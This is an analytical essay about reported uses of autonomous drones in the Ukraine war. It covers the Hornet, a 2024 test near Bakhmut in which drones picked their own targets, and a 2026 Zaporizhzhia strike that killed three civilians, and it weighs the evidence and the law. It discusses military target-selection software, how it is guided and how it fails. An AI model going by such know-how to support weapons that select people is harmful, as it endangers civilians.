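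The Hornet costs about $5,000, carries a five-kilogram warhead and can fly up to 200 kilometres. Ukraine's campaign against supply trucks began in earnest in April 2026. The monitoring group Tochnyi located 55 strikes by Hornets and other drones on Russian logistics vehicles that month and 130 in May, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's new middle strike drone campaign aims to strangle Russian logistics* (2026).

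*How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* (Okunev, 2026) gives the clearest account of how a crew uses the Hornet, and it contradicts the commentary. Okunev spent several days with two operators from the Omega special forces. The drone follows an automated route past the jammers at the front while the crew watches its video. When they spot a military vehicle, the operator gives a "confirm" command and places a cursor over it. The software then locks on and flies the drone to impact, even if the driver speeds up or swerves.

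Omega was flying around Pokrovsk, but what the Azov Corps has published about its own Hornets at Mariupol also suggests that pilots find the targets. Militarnyi's *1st Azov Corps in Mariupol Begins Destroying Russian Logistics With Hornet Drones* (2026) reports an announcement in which Azov credits pilots who patrol roads up to 160 kilometres behind the front. The corps also stressed that high-resolution video lets operators tell military targets from civilian traffic, according to UNITED24 Media, an outlet linked to the Ukrainian government. Azov also added Starlink satellite terminals to its Hornets, which a drone meant to find targets on its own would have little need for.

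The maker's advertising is more ambiguous. An early pamphlet offered target recognition and terminal guidance, on a platform "adapting to changing conditions without human intervention". The phrase refers to processing battlefield data, but a reader could easily think it also covers the attack. Schmidt has said that a weapon which makes the decision on its own "would be terrible", and Ukrainians told Chivers that Schmidt's engineers had not programmed their weapons for full autonomy.

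Two reports fit the commentary better. Okunev also wrote that the Hornet's AI handles target detection, terminal guidance and impact in "fully automated modes". And 24 Канал, again citing Janes, said that most Hornets fly a preprogrammed route, while some fly to the target under an operator's direct control. But a preprogrammed route may only bring the drone to a stretch of road where a crew then looks for trucks, as Omega's crew did, or it may end at a depot that someone chose beforehand, so most Hornets don't necessarily find their targets without a person.

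It is unclear how a Hornet behaves if it loses its link before anyone has confirmed a target. Euromaidan Press (2026) reported that the drone's software recognises military targets automatically and can steer to a hit after the operator loses contact. If it can do both without anyone confirming the target, some Hornets may have selected the trucks they attacked, though Okunev describes no such attack.

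The commentary may also have treated separate operations as one. The strikes on Mariupol reported on 6 June hit the port, and Azov carried them out with Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces and its security service, according to Militarnyi's *Azov Corps, USF, and SSU Strike Key Infrastructure at Mariupol Port* (2026). The photographs of trucks hit by Hornets near the city date from May.

In one Azov video described by The Kyiv Independent, Russian mechanics are changing the melted tyres of a burnt-out vehicle when another drone dives at them. If an operator had put the cursor on the men, a person chose them and a machine carried out the attack. As with the Kargu-2 in Libya, the images alone don't show whether this happened, but in Ukraine, unlike in Libya, crews have described how they work and say they choose the targets.

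### What Ukraine allows and how it defends it

UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. It also says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. Both statements can be true if the rules are internal instructions, but then outsiders have little means of checking whether units follow them. "Interception" normally means bringing down aircraft, so the requirement may not cover a drone attacking trucks.

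If the rule allows terminal guidance, it must require a person to verify the target before the drone locks on. It can't require a check in the last seconds before impact, because terminal guidance exists for moments when nobody can make one. A test like the one near Bakhmut in 2024, in which ten drones reportedly attacked whatever they found, would break the rule on any reading.

Ukrainian statements that describe a weapon as "autonomous" may mean only that it is unmanned. CSIS found that the country had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon and that its military used the two words interchangeably. In December 2024, for example, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but soldiers operated the robots by remote control.

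Ukraine defends its use of battlefield AI by saying that it is fighting a much larger country for its survival. Its commanders want to replace soldiers with machines because they are short of troops. Fedorov told The New York Times in 2025, when he was first deputy prime minister, that Ukraine had to field AI-powered drones quickly and in large numbers or risk defeat. He said the government was encouraging "every stage of autonomy". Yurii, a doctor who now commands a drone platoon, told Chivers that other countries "should have stopped the war early on" if they were worried about what it might unleash.

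This is a strong argument for terminal guidance, but a weaker one for letting drones choose whom to attack. A pilot can already avoid much of the problem by marking the target from outside the jammer's range, and then a person still makes the choice. The argument for letting drones choose would be stronger if Russia's jammers regularly cut the link before a pilot could see any target. Ukraine would then have to choose between drones that select their own targets and drones that often fail. This is a realistic possibility because Russia has jammers that cover much larger areas than the portable ones.

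Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, accepts that a country facing destruction will use whatever it has. But he told UNITED24 Media that keeping a "human in the loop" is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are constantly pressured to defer to the machine's speed and authority. His objection is weak when a pilot finds a tank and marks it himself, but stronger when software proposes the target and the operator only confirms it. Omega's crew described days of almost non-stop launches from five in the morning, and at that pace confirming could easily become a habit.

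### Whether terminal guidance counts

Jamming explains why a drone has to finish an attack alone, but the drone can do so without having chosen the target. Scientific American's *Lethal AI Weapons Are on the Rise. What’s Next?* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying in 2024 that it was "pretty well accepted" that Ukraine had moved to fully autonomous weapons because jamming was so effective, but this does not follow from jamming alone. Euromaidan Press's *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* quotes an AI programmer in Ukraine's National Guard who described the existing technology as "task-level autonomy", such as tracking, terminal guidance and locking on to an image. Peter Asaro, vice chair of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, also places the moral line at the capacity to select targets autonomously, which a drone that can only lock on to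 an image does not have.

Others want more than a human choosing the target. The sociologist Lucy Suchman holds that a person must verify the target by eye and be able to call off the strike if, for instance, civilians enter the area. Lipa's attack on the warehouse met the first condition but failed the second once the link was lost. Russell proposes that a drone's computer have no connection to its firing circuit, so that only a remote operator could set off the warhead. Nobody could then set off the warhead of a jammed drone, and armies would lose their main reason for buying terminal guidance.

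Defenders of terminal guidance can reply that armies have used fire-and-forget missiles for decades. A soldier with an American Javelin locks the missile on to the heat image of a tank and fires. The missile then steers itself, and nobody can recall it. With pixel lock, a person similarly chooses the target and the drone steers itself to it. Both weapons fit the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon.

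But "fire-and-forget" also covers weapons that receive only a description of the target before launch. Britain's Brimstone missile could search for vehicles in this way. In 2007 the British military hastily redesigned it for Afghanistan, fearing that it might mistake a bus full of schoolchildren for a truckload of insurgents. A drone that looks for anything resembling a truck has more in common with the original Brimstone than with a Javelin, so the precedent of fire-and-forget weapons does little to help its defenders.

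Even for drones that only follow a marked target, the comparison has limits. NORDA's test used a single car among open fields, in daylight, with nothing in the way. In traffic or a crowd, tracking software might switch from the marked vehicle to the one beside it, and the drone would then attack something nobody had chosen. Armies also mostly save the Javelin for tanks because it costs more than $100,000. The Fourth Law's module costs $50 to $100, which makes it affordable to send a self-steering weapon after one person.

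Developers can also change a drone's software after delivery. Schmidt's engineers sent updates for the Bumblebee that crews downloaded at the front. The drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn told Scientific American that changing "a couple lines of code" could be enough to let the machine decide what to attack. He said a government could remove those lines before an inspection and put them back afterwards. He thinks inspectors may have to rely on the code in drones that soldiers capture or shoot down.

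## The 2024 test near Bakhmut: drones released to kill whoever was in an area

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, says soldiers have already let software decide whom to attack. He described a test in which a Ukrainian unit sent ten quadcopters to a stretch of the front near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and left them to kill whatever they found there. New Scientist made his account public on 10 June 2026, about two years after the test, in *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*.

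### Ten drones and a stretch of the front

The quadcopters flew for about ten minutes to the chosen area, three to five kilometres away, and then switched to "Terminator mode", according to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* (2026). In this mode an AI model searched for targets and the drone attacked what it found. The soldiers who launched the drones could neither follow the search nor stop it. "You cannot see the video, nothing," Kokhanovskyy said. He said they launched the drones knowing that everything in the area "will be dead".

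Other crews later flew piloted drones over the area to see what had happened. They found that the ten drones had hit "a couple of soldiers and one truck", Kokhanovskyy said in remarks carried by Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication*.

That makes about three targets for ten drones, much less than "everything". The other drones may have missed, dived at the same targets or run out of power before they found anything. Ordinary small drones usually succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, so three hits from ten would be a good result. But one test with ten drones is too small to show that the software did better than pilots.

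It is less clear what the software was searching for. In *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, Wilkins describes an "unidentified" AI model that sought out human targets. But the drones also hit a truck, so the software must have targeted vehicles too, unless it was targeting the people inside. If the soldiers were standing beside the truck, the software may have targeted only the truck, and they died because they were close to it. Kokhanovskyy's "everything" suggests that the software searched for both people and vehicles, but only a record of what each drone detected could settle the question.

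### What he knew and what he heard

Kokhanovskyy was not at the test, which he said a military unit carried out. He speaks of it as something "we tried", so he may well know firsthand how engineers programmed the drones, but he must have learned from others what happened after the launch.

The crew did not see the attack either, because there was no video link, and the piloted drones arrived after it was over. Their cameras could show bodies and a damaged truck, but not necessarily what had caused the damage. Both armies were using artillery and piloted drones on that front, and an operator who expects to find the results of a test may credit the test drones with a hit by another weapon.

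Nobody else has publicly confirmed the story. UNITED24 Media wrote in August 2026 that Kokhanovskyy's statements were still the only evidence that soldiers had died in this way. Gerald Mako, who researches military AI, wrote in Small Wars Journal that the Ukrainian government had not confirmed the test and was unlikely to. He also wrote that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes a violation harder to verify and easier to deny. Without such records, Kokhanovskyy's account would be harder to prove even if it is true.

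The date of the test is uncertain. Mako puts it around the middle of 2024, near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. According to Glavnoe, Kokhanovskyy said it took place during Ukrainian counteroffensive operations. But Ukraine's large counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russian troops were attacking at Chasiv Yar. He may have meant a local counterattack, or the test may have taken place before mid-2024.

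Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in saying that full autonomy worked. He thinks Ukraine should loosen its rules on autonomous attack, and he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). But if he had invented the story, he would probably have claimed more than two soldiers and a truck, and he would have been unlikely to volunteer that he wasn't there. His account is plausible and describes nothing beyond the technology of 2024, but it is second-hand testimony from one person.

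In Libya, the main doubt was whether soldiers had used an operator to fly a drone that could also fly without one. If Kokhanovskyy is right that the drones near Bakhmut had no connection at all, no operator could have controlled them. The doubt there is whether the attack happened as he heard it did.

Much of the coverage left out that doubt. Wilkins called the deaths "confirmed", although Kokhanovskyy was only repeating what others had found, and described one drone that loitered for ten minutes before attacking, instead of ten drones. The headline of Tyson (2026), *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*, states the killings as fact. Reports based on the same interview also gave different numbers of dead. "A couple of soldiers" became two in *Line Crossed?*, "several" in dev.ua's report and "at least two" in Castellanos-Jankiewicz's article. The experts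 who told reporters in August that they knew of no confirmed use against people had presumably heard of the test, which had been in the news for two months, but they were right not to count it as confirmed.

### Why it was a test, and what Ukraine says

Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that the Terminator project had not moved forward because of existing restrictions. "We never implemented it more widely," he said. According to dev.ua, people in the defence industry told the magazine that the government currently forbids the use of AI in the final stage of attacks on enemy personnel. That ban is narrower than the defence ministry's general ban on fully autonomous operation. It would fit reports from 2023 that Ukrainian drones had found and attacked vehicles without human help but had not been used on infantry.

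The word "currently" doesn't make clear whether the rule existed at the time of the test. If it did, the unit broke it or had special permission. If the rule came later, the test may have been one of the reasons for it.

Ukraine's military maintains that it follows international humanitarian law. Mako writes that the country officially does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, and that it has supported UN resolutions stressing the human role in the use of force. A government could truthfully say all this after a single experiment, because testing a weapon is not the same as fielding it. The distinction made no difference to the two soldiers, and it matters little for the red line, since Guterres and Spoljaric did not exempt trials on live targets. But one trial does not show that armies now routinely kill this way.

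Some Ukrainian specialists welcomed the news. Yevgeny Ievlev, a serviceman, said in Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* that unmanned technology had done much to offset Russia's advantage in troop numbers. The aviation expert Konstantin Kryvolap conceded that no sensible person would give AI such authority in peacetime, but said that in war doing so lets an army strike despite jamming.

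Roman Svitan, a military expert and flight instructor, described "Terminator" differently from Kokhanovskyy, as a program that takes over when a drone loses contact with its operator. He said this happens far beyond friendly positions, when the drone has used too much power to return, so it cannot attack the soldiers who launched it. Kokhanovskyy's drones had no operator, so Svitan may be describing a later version or another product with the same nickname. His version would be easier to justify, because a pilot would look for a target first and the software would choose one only if jamming cut the link. But it would also be easier to use often, since crews could carry it on every flight as a backup.

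The technology has advanced since the test. In March 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry announced that it would let Ukrainian and allied companies train AI models on millions of drone videos, many of which show attacks on soldiers. The New York Times' *Ukraine to Make Drone Videos Available for Training A.I. Models* (2026) explained that the videos are useful partly because they show how people try to escape at the last moment, by jumping aside, shooting at the drone or throwing things at it. It added that Ukrainian officials say humans will still decide whether to use lethal force.

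By September, the ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, had tested drones that can detect and strike moving ground targets autonomously. Systems from six of the seven companies passed, and the testers recommended them for purchase, according to OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database. The entry does not make clear whether an operator confirms the target before the drone strikes. If no operator does, Ukraine is preparing to buy a kind of weapon it says it does not deploy; otherwise, these drones are closer to the Hornet than to Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters.

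### Whether choosing the area is enough

According to Kokhanovskyy, soldiers chose the area and time of the Bakhmut attack, and software selected the targets. The drones therefore meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* distinguishes weapons that need a person's authorisation, weapons that a person supervises and can override, and weapons that operate without either. Once in the air, the ten drones were in the third category. If the software selected the two soldiers as targets, a machine selected and killed people.

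Supporters of AI targeting answer that people had already made the important choice. They told The New York Times that releasing an autonomous drone at soldiers miles away is no different from firing artillery at a distant target. On this view, a commander who shells a trench decides that the people in it are the enemy and is responsible for that decision, and the unit near Bakhmut did much the same. If the unit could lawfully have shelled the area, it is hard to see why sending ten small drones instead would put the attack outside human control.

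The law supports part of this argument. Burak Oktenli, a specialist in the governance of autonomous systems, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) that the rules on sparing civilians bind a commander who sends a drone swarm just as they bind one who orders an artillery strike. The Cipher Brief argues that accountability cannot depend on an operator's final approval under fire and has to begin earlier, when people design the system and set its limits. But it makes this case mainly for air defence, where waiting for a human to approve each shot can get people killed. For slower decisions with grave consequences, it says people should stay in charge. An attack on soldiers in a field, planned in advance and ten minutes' flight away, looks more like one of those slower decisions.

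Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks control over such drones is an illusion, because nobody can verify what they detected or targeted, even after the strike. This claim is too strong for Bakhmut, where pilots checked the results with other drones. But those checks could not show what the ten drones had passed over, or why one of them targeted this man. Nobody could call back the quadcopters either, whereas an artillery crew with an observer can correct its aim or stop after the first shells.

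Oktenli worries about responsibility, which in law depends on a human decision with foreseeable results. Engineers determine where that decision is made when they design the weapon. "A commander cannot retroactively locate a human decision that the architecture never required," he writes. He wants lawyers to review this before a swarm flies, and he wants the drones to keep a tamper-proof record of what their sensors detected and the software's level of confidence. The Bakhmut drones could hardly have provided such a record, since they had no link for sending data and each drone's memory was presumably destroyed in the explosion.

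Yet if the drones hit only enemy soldiers and a military truck, whoever ordered the launch was clearly responsible. That person expected the drones to kill everyone they found, and the drones acted roughly as expected. Responsibility is hard to assign when the software does something its users did not expect, such as attacking a farmer or turning back toward its own side.

Responsibility aside, the comparison with artillery also fails when a soldier tries to surrender. A shell does not follow anyone, so a soldier who survives the first explosions can climb out of the trench with his hands up, and the crew can stop firing if an observer sees him. A drone that has locked on to him will follow him as he moves and, as Hitoshi Nasu warned about the Kargu-2, may not recognise surrender. Kokhanovskyy's promise that everything in the area would be dead sounds close to an illegal order to spare nobody.

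The ICRC wants to prohibit every autonomous weapon that targets people, including a drone that could recognise surrender. Even if a commander chooses the area carefully, software still selects the people inside it as targets.

### An illustrative calculation

The argument from area also depends on who is in the area. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an area holds 20 combatants and 980 civilians, and that the drones carry software meant to attack only combatants. If the software correctly flags 95 percent of the combatants and wrongly flags 5 percent of the civilians, most people would call it accurate, but it would flag 19 combatants and 49 civilians.

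The software flags 19 of the 20 combatants and 49 of the 980 civilians (5 percent), so only about 28 percent of the 68 people flagged are combatants. If ten drones each attacked a different flagged person at random, they would hit about three combatants and seven civilians on average.

The software correctly identifies nearly all the combatants and mistakes only a small share of civilians for combatants. But there are so many civilians that those mistaken for combatants outnumber the combatants correctly identified. The next table uses the same 20 combatants and error rates and changes only the number of civilians.

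| Civilians in the area | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Combatants as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 19 | 1 | 95% |
| 380 | 19 | 19 | 50% |
| 980 | 19 | 49 | 28% |

Better software would help, but for 95 percent of the people it flags to be combatants, it could wrongly flag only one of 980 civilians, an error rate of about 0.1 percent instead of 5. The war in Ukraine makes such accuracy harder to reach. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War*, troops there sometimes wear civilian clothes to avoid drones, and autonomous targeting systems struggle to tell combatants from civilians.

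The software at Bakhmut may not have been designed to distinguish combatants from civilians. If it attacked "everything", as Kokhanovskyy said, it would have flagged all 1,000 people in the first example, and only 2 percent of them would have been combatants. With no civilians present, it would have flagged only combatants, though some of them might have been wounded or trying to surrender. The case for such a weapon therefore depends on knowing who is in the area, which the software does not help determine.

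The unit may have had good reason to think that only Russian soldiers were in the area. It was near the front at Bakhmut, most residents had left long before, and reconnaissance drones could have watched the ground. But the quadcopters needed about ten minutes to arrive and then searched for an unknown time, and no one could signal them if a civilian walked in.

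## Zaporizhzhia, July 2026: three civilians killed by a drone without a pilot

On 6 July 2026, less than a month after New Scientist published Kokhanovskyy's account, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine, and this time investigators had wreckage to examine. The drone hit a wall near a petrol station and exploded. The shrapnel killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was running away, and two men. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) names the men as Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

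*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reported the case in The New York Times on 24 August. Guterres and Spoljaric published their appeal the next day, and Louis (2026) noted the coincidence in *UN, Red Cross heads warn autonomous weapons*. The appeal mentions no particular attack, and UN and Red Cross officials had probably agreed on the text before the news broke.

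### The attack on the petrol station

The drone was a Molniya, a small Russian type that looks like a model aeroplane. Ukrainian experts and military officials told Kramer that its operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station. They said that once it got close, its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. The drone never reached them because, according to the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, it failed to get round a building near the station.

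Kramer's sources say "most likely" because the drone didn't hit a tank. They inferred its target from software that Ukrainian officials say they recovered. It is also unclear whether the drone had selected a tank before it crashed. If it had, that selection put it on the course that ended at the wall. If it was still following its route to the station, a navigation error killed the three people, and a drone with only stored coordinates could have made the same error. Kramer's article is consistent with both, because it describes the drone as choosing a target once it was near and also as crashing while it tried to navigate toward the station.

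Later accounts often leave out the wall. *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), an opinion piece in Help Net Security by the security strategist Matthew Rosenquist, says that the drone "struck a gas station". Readers could easily conclude that the software found and hit its target.

This attack is also easy to confuse with others. On 9 July the Ukrainian news agency УНН's *Армия рф атаковала АЗС в Запорожье* (2026) reported another drone attack on a petrol station in the city, which killed one person and wounded three. Khomenko's *Russian FPV Drone Allegedly Reaches Zaporizhzhia for the First Time* describes a drone, possibly flown by a pilot using video, hitting a gas module at a filling station there one April. If a pilot was flying it, Russian pilots had attacked the same kind of object, so a drone heading for propane tanks isn't in itself a sign of autonomy.

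Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia was aiming its test drones at pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. Nobody has explained the choice. One guess is that propane tanks are convenient test targets because they are large, stand in the open, look much the same everywhere and burn visibly when hit.

### What investigators found in the wreckage

The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the exiled Russian news outlet's summary of the Times report. The Ukrainians who examined the wreckage of this drone and others found no antennas for communicating with an operator.

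A pilot who flies by radio needs the drone to send back video, so the radio silence and missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody was steering it by radio. A fibre-optic cable could explain both, because it carries video and commands without radio. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) describes Russia as turning to fibre-optic drones as well as autonomous ones. But specialists who noticed missing antennas are unlikely to have overlooked a spool of cable, and none of the reports mentions one. A more plausible alternative is that the drone was flying to coordinates stored before launch, which could also be true of the V2U.

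The drones did carry video cameras. Since they could not send the pictures to anyone, the cameras presumably served the computer on board.

That computer was a Jetson Orin, a module that the American chip company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. Outsiders have checked this evidence more thoroughly than any other. Ukrainian officials showed Times reporters the debris of two Molniyas, and the reporters photographed the modules inside. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs what they were.

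Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS researcher who studied the V2U, told Kramer that the module "is the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. But a drone that only follows a target someone has already picked may carry the same module as one that picks its own. In June 2025, Ukrainian specialists found a similar module in a new version of the Shahed with a camera and video guidance. Militarnyi writes that it compared objects in the camera's view with stored models, for terminal guidance or for automatic target selection.

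Knowing the type of drone doesn't establish whether a person could control it, either. According to Militarnyi, the V2U has a two-way link over LTE, a mobile phone standard, but the Ukrainian analysis that Bondar relies on found no parts for operator control in the V2Us it covered. Russia may well build the drone in more than one version. For the same reason, investigators in Zaporizhzhia could not assume that one Molniya worked like another.

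The recovered software is the most important evidence. Ukrainian officials said that the Nvidia module was not encrypted, so specialists could read its contents. They found images of terrain, which the drone could compare with the landscape below to stay on course. They also found code that they said showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. According to Militarnyi, these included petrol station infrastructure.

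The terrain images suggest that much of the hardware could have been for navigating by landmarks, which also requires a camera and a capable computer but no antenna. The evidence other than the code would also fit a Molniya that flew itself to a point on a map and crashed just short of it. The claim that a machine was selecting the target therefore depends on the code. The public descriptions of the code come from the Ukrainian side, and the Times's photograph of a circuit board doesn't show what the software on it did.

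Even if those descriptions are accurate, operators might have chosen that particular tank from a satellite photograph and loaded its image before launch. The drone would then have been looking for that one tank, which is closer to terminal guidance. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the weapon "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". He could have meant individual objects or kinds of object. The virtual training suggests he meant kinds, because software needs pictures of many tanks from many angles to recognise propane tanks in general, and simulated scenes are an easy way to get them. The categories that Militarnyi mentions also support this reading.

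It is not entirely clear which drone the code came from. Kramer writes that the forensic team examined wreckage from the deadly attack, and describes the unencrypted chip as the one in that attack. But the drone that killed the three people exploded, and Meduza noticed that its wreckage does not appear in the Times article. If specialists read the code from a Molniya that had failed to detonate, they had to infer that the fatal drone was running the same software. That would be reasonable for drones launched at the same city in the same weeks, though engineers may vary the software between drones during tests.

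Earlier evidence supports the inference. Before 6 July, Ukraine had recovered wreckage with a camera, a minicomputer and no antenna, and its officials say that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in the city since May. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the Ukrainian government, said that AI-driven V2U drones had attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv that same month, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). If both types of drone targeted petrol stations, Russian engineers may have used the same trained software in both.

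The Ukrainian specialists' explanation also predates Kramer's Times article by more than six weeks. On 7 July, the day after the attack, Beskrestnov said on the radio that Russia had begun putting AI into ordinary Molniyas, as NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) reported. By 9 July, Ivan Fedorov, the head of the regional administration (not the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov), had announced the first confirmed interception of the AI version. These statements are not independent confirmations, however, because they all come from Ukrainian officials and advisers who had access to much the same information.

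### What officials, analysts and companies concluded

Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the air defences in Zaporizhzhia, told Kramer that "machines are making decisions to strike" and called this a risk for the whole world. His fellow commanders first suspected autonomy when they saw the Nvidia modules and the missing antennas. Kramer writes that further investigation confirmed their suspicion.

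Bondar was more careful, saying that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians. She had good reason to limit the claim to documented civilian deaths, because she had already concluded that Russia had probably used the fully autonomous V2U in combat. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, dropped both limits and wrote that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted "without a human in the loop". That would include the deaths of soldiers, about which Bondar had said nothing.

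Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, expressed deep concern about reports of the three deaths, according to OECD's *UN Raises Alarm Over AI-Powered Lethal Drones Causing Civilian Deaths in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database. Türk was reacting to the reports, so his concern is not further evidence that they are true.

In Meduza's podcast *Forget 'The Terminator'* (2026), Anna Nadibaidze, who studies Russian military AI at the University of Southern Denmark, argued that calling the drone a "killer robot" misses what matters about it. The interviewer asked whether Ukrainian assessments deserve the same caution as Russian military journals. Some caution is warranted, because Ukraine wants its allies to stop Western electronics from reaching Russia, and a story about an American chip and a student's death helps make that case.

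But Ukraine is also developing such weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov told the Times that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in occupied Crimea that select their own targets, and Meduza adds that no one has reported any deaths from those tests. The government therefore has little to gain from persuading the world that self-targeting drones are immoral, so its officials are less likely to have invented the finding, though they could still have been too quick to treat a suspicion as proven.

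Russia had not publicly acknowledged the attack when Yildirim wrote about it on 24 August, so there is no Russian account to compare. In the Libyan case, the drone's maker and Turkish military sources did give their own accounts.

Nvidia commented only on the hardware, describing the module as an ordinary consumer product that students, developers and startups buy for many useful purposes. The company doesn't sell the Jetson in Russia but said that resellers offer it widely and that it cannot track products after a sale. Yildirim notes that the circuit board carrying the chip was stamped "Made in China".

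Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in 2022. Ukrainian military intelligence has since reported finding an Nvidia Jetson computer in a Russian cruise missile, and OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* points out that this model came out in 2023. It must therefore have reached Russia some other way. To limit autonomous weapons by controlling their parts, governments would have to control a cheap computer that students buy second-hand.

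### Selecting an object and selecting a person

If the Ukrainian account is right in every detail, people chose the city, the petrol station and the moment of launch, engineers chose propane tanks as a type of target, and the software selected the particular tank. On that account, neither a person nor a machine selected Bubynets, Svirin or Karpiy, who died because they happened to be near the drone's path.

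The appeal's red line is about machines targeting humans, so a good deal depends on whether this difference matters.

One reason to doubt that this strike crossed the red line is that the moral objection to machines targeting people is about how they treat those people. Soka Gakkai International's complaint that autonomous targeting erases the individual behind the data fits a weapon that scans a crowd, scores each body against a profile and attacks the best match. By all accounts, the Molniya's software wasn't assessing people. The three died as bystanders die when a guided missile goes astray, which is terrible but familiar. If every such death counted as autonomous targeting of humans, the phrase would no longer describe anything new, and any self-guided weapon that killed a passer-by would cross the red line, including a ship's defensive gun whose shells came down on a fishing boat.

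The difference also affects who is to blame and for what. Local officials described the targets as civilian objects. Unless the station was serving some military purpose, the attack was illegal from the moment someone programmed the drone to go there, and a pilot at the controls would not have made it legal. Rosenquist thinks the gravest danger is that governments will deliberately use autonomous weapons against civilians, but would accept the same weapons against military targets. On this view, the worst decision in Zaporizhzhia was the one a person made to send the drone to the station. Concentrating on what the software did in the last seconds could even help the people who sent the drone avoid blame.

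Treaty drafters would also need different rules for the two cases. A ban on weapons that target people would not clearly cover a drone that targets propane tanks. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants limits on the types of target and the situations of use. Those limits could cover this drone, because civilians come and go all day at a city petrol station.

However, the distinction makes no difference to the three people who died, or to their families. Drivers and staff stand next to the pumps and tanks at a petrol station, so anyone who trains a drone to find such tanks and sends it into a city knows that it will probably explode near people. In practice, a target profile of an object that people gather around is not very different from a profile of people. The same is true of the recruitment centres on Russia's reported target list, where a drone might recognise the building and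 kill whoever was inside.

A pilot watching a video feed could have seen a young woman running and turned the drone away. Nobody has reported that the Molniya could recognise a person, let alone abort because of one. If it couldn't, she was spared the indignity of being assessed by a machine only because the drone couldn't detect her, which is hardly better for her.

International law makes it harder still to separate the object from the people near it. If the station had been a lawful target, the attackers would still have had to weigh the expected civilian deaths against the military gain and take precautions to reduce them. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that these assessments require human judgment. Whoever launched the drone was the last person able to make them, and did not know who would be at the station when it arrived. The same is true of a cruise missile, so the lack of human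 judgment after launch is a reason to restrict where armies send such weapons, but it doesn't show that the drone selected people.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different questions. The distinction helps to establish which rule an attack broke and whether a machine picked out a human being. It is much less useful for judging how dangerous a weapon is to the people around it, or how badly its users behaved. An autonomous drone may have killed the three civilians, but even the Ukrainian account does not support the claim that it targeted them.

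### From propane tanks to people

The technical difference between the two kinds of selection is small, because engineers can train the same kind of software to recognise people, although people move, hide and vary more than propane tanks do. If Ukraine's account is correct, Russia could make a version of the Zaporizhzhia drone that selects people, mainly by changing what it trains the software to look for.

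Engineers could also use the "person" category to protect people, by making the drone break off when it detects someone near the target. Kramer reports that some experts want AI to be mandatory in future weapons, because a bomb or shell can't detect what it will hit. The attack on the petrol station shows that adding AI to a weapon does not by itself make it safer for civilians. It doesn't refute those experts, since nobody claims that this drone was programmed to break off when it detected people.

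Russian drones may already have selected people as targets. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), another AI-written database entry, reports that V2Us had attacked groups of people, including at markets. If the software picked out the groups, those attacks would fit the appeal's wording much better than the one in Zaporizhzhia. But someone could also have set a market as a drone's destination, as they could a petrol station, and the entry does not distinguish between the two possibilities. Bondar evidently did not count the market attacks when she called Zaporizhzhia the first documented case of civilian deaths.

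There is better evidence that some Russian developers want such weapons. In its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), the American AI company Anthropic described misuse of its Claude models that it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including misuse related to conventional weapons. Six cases involved weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

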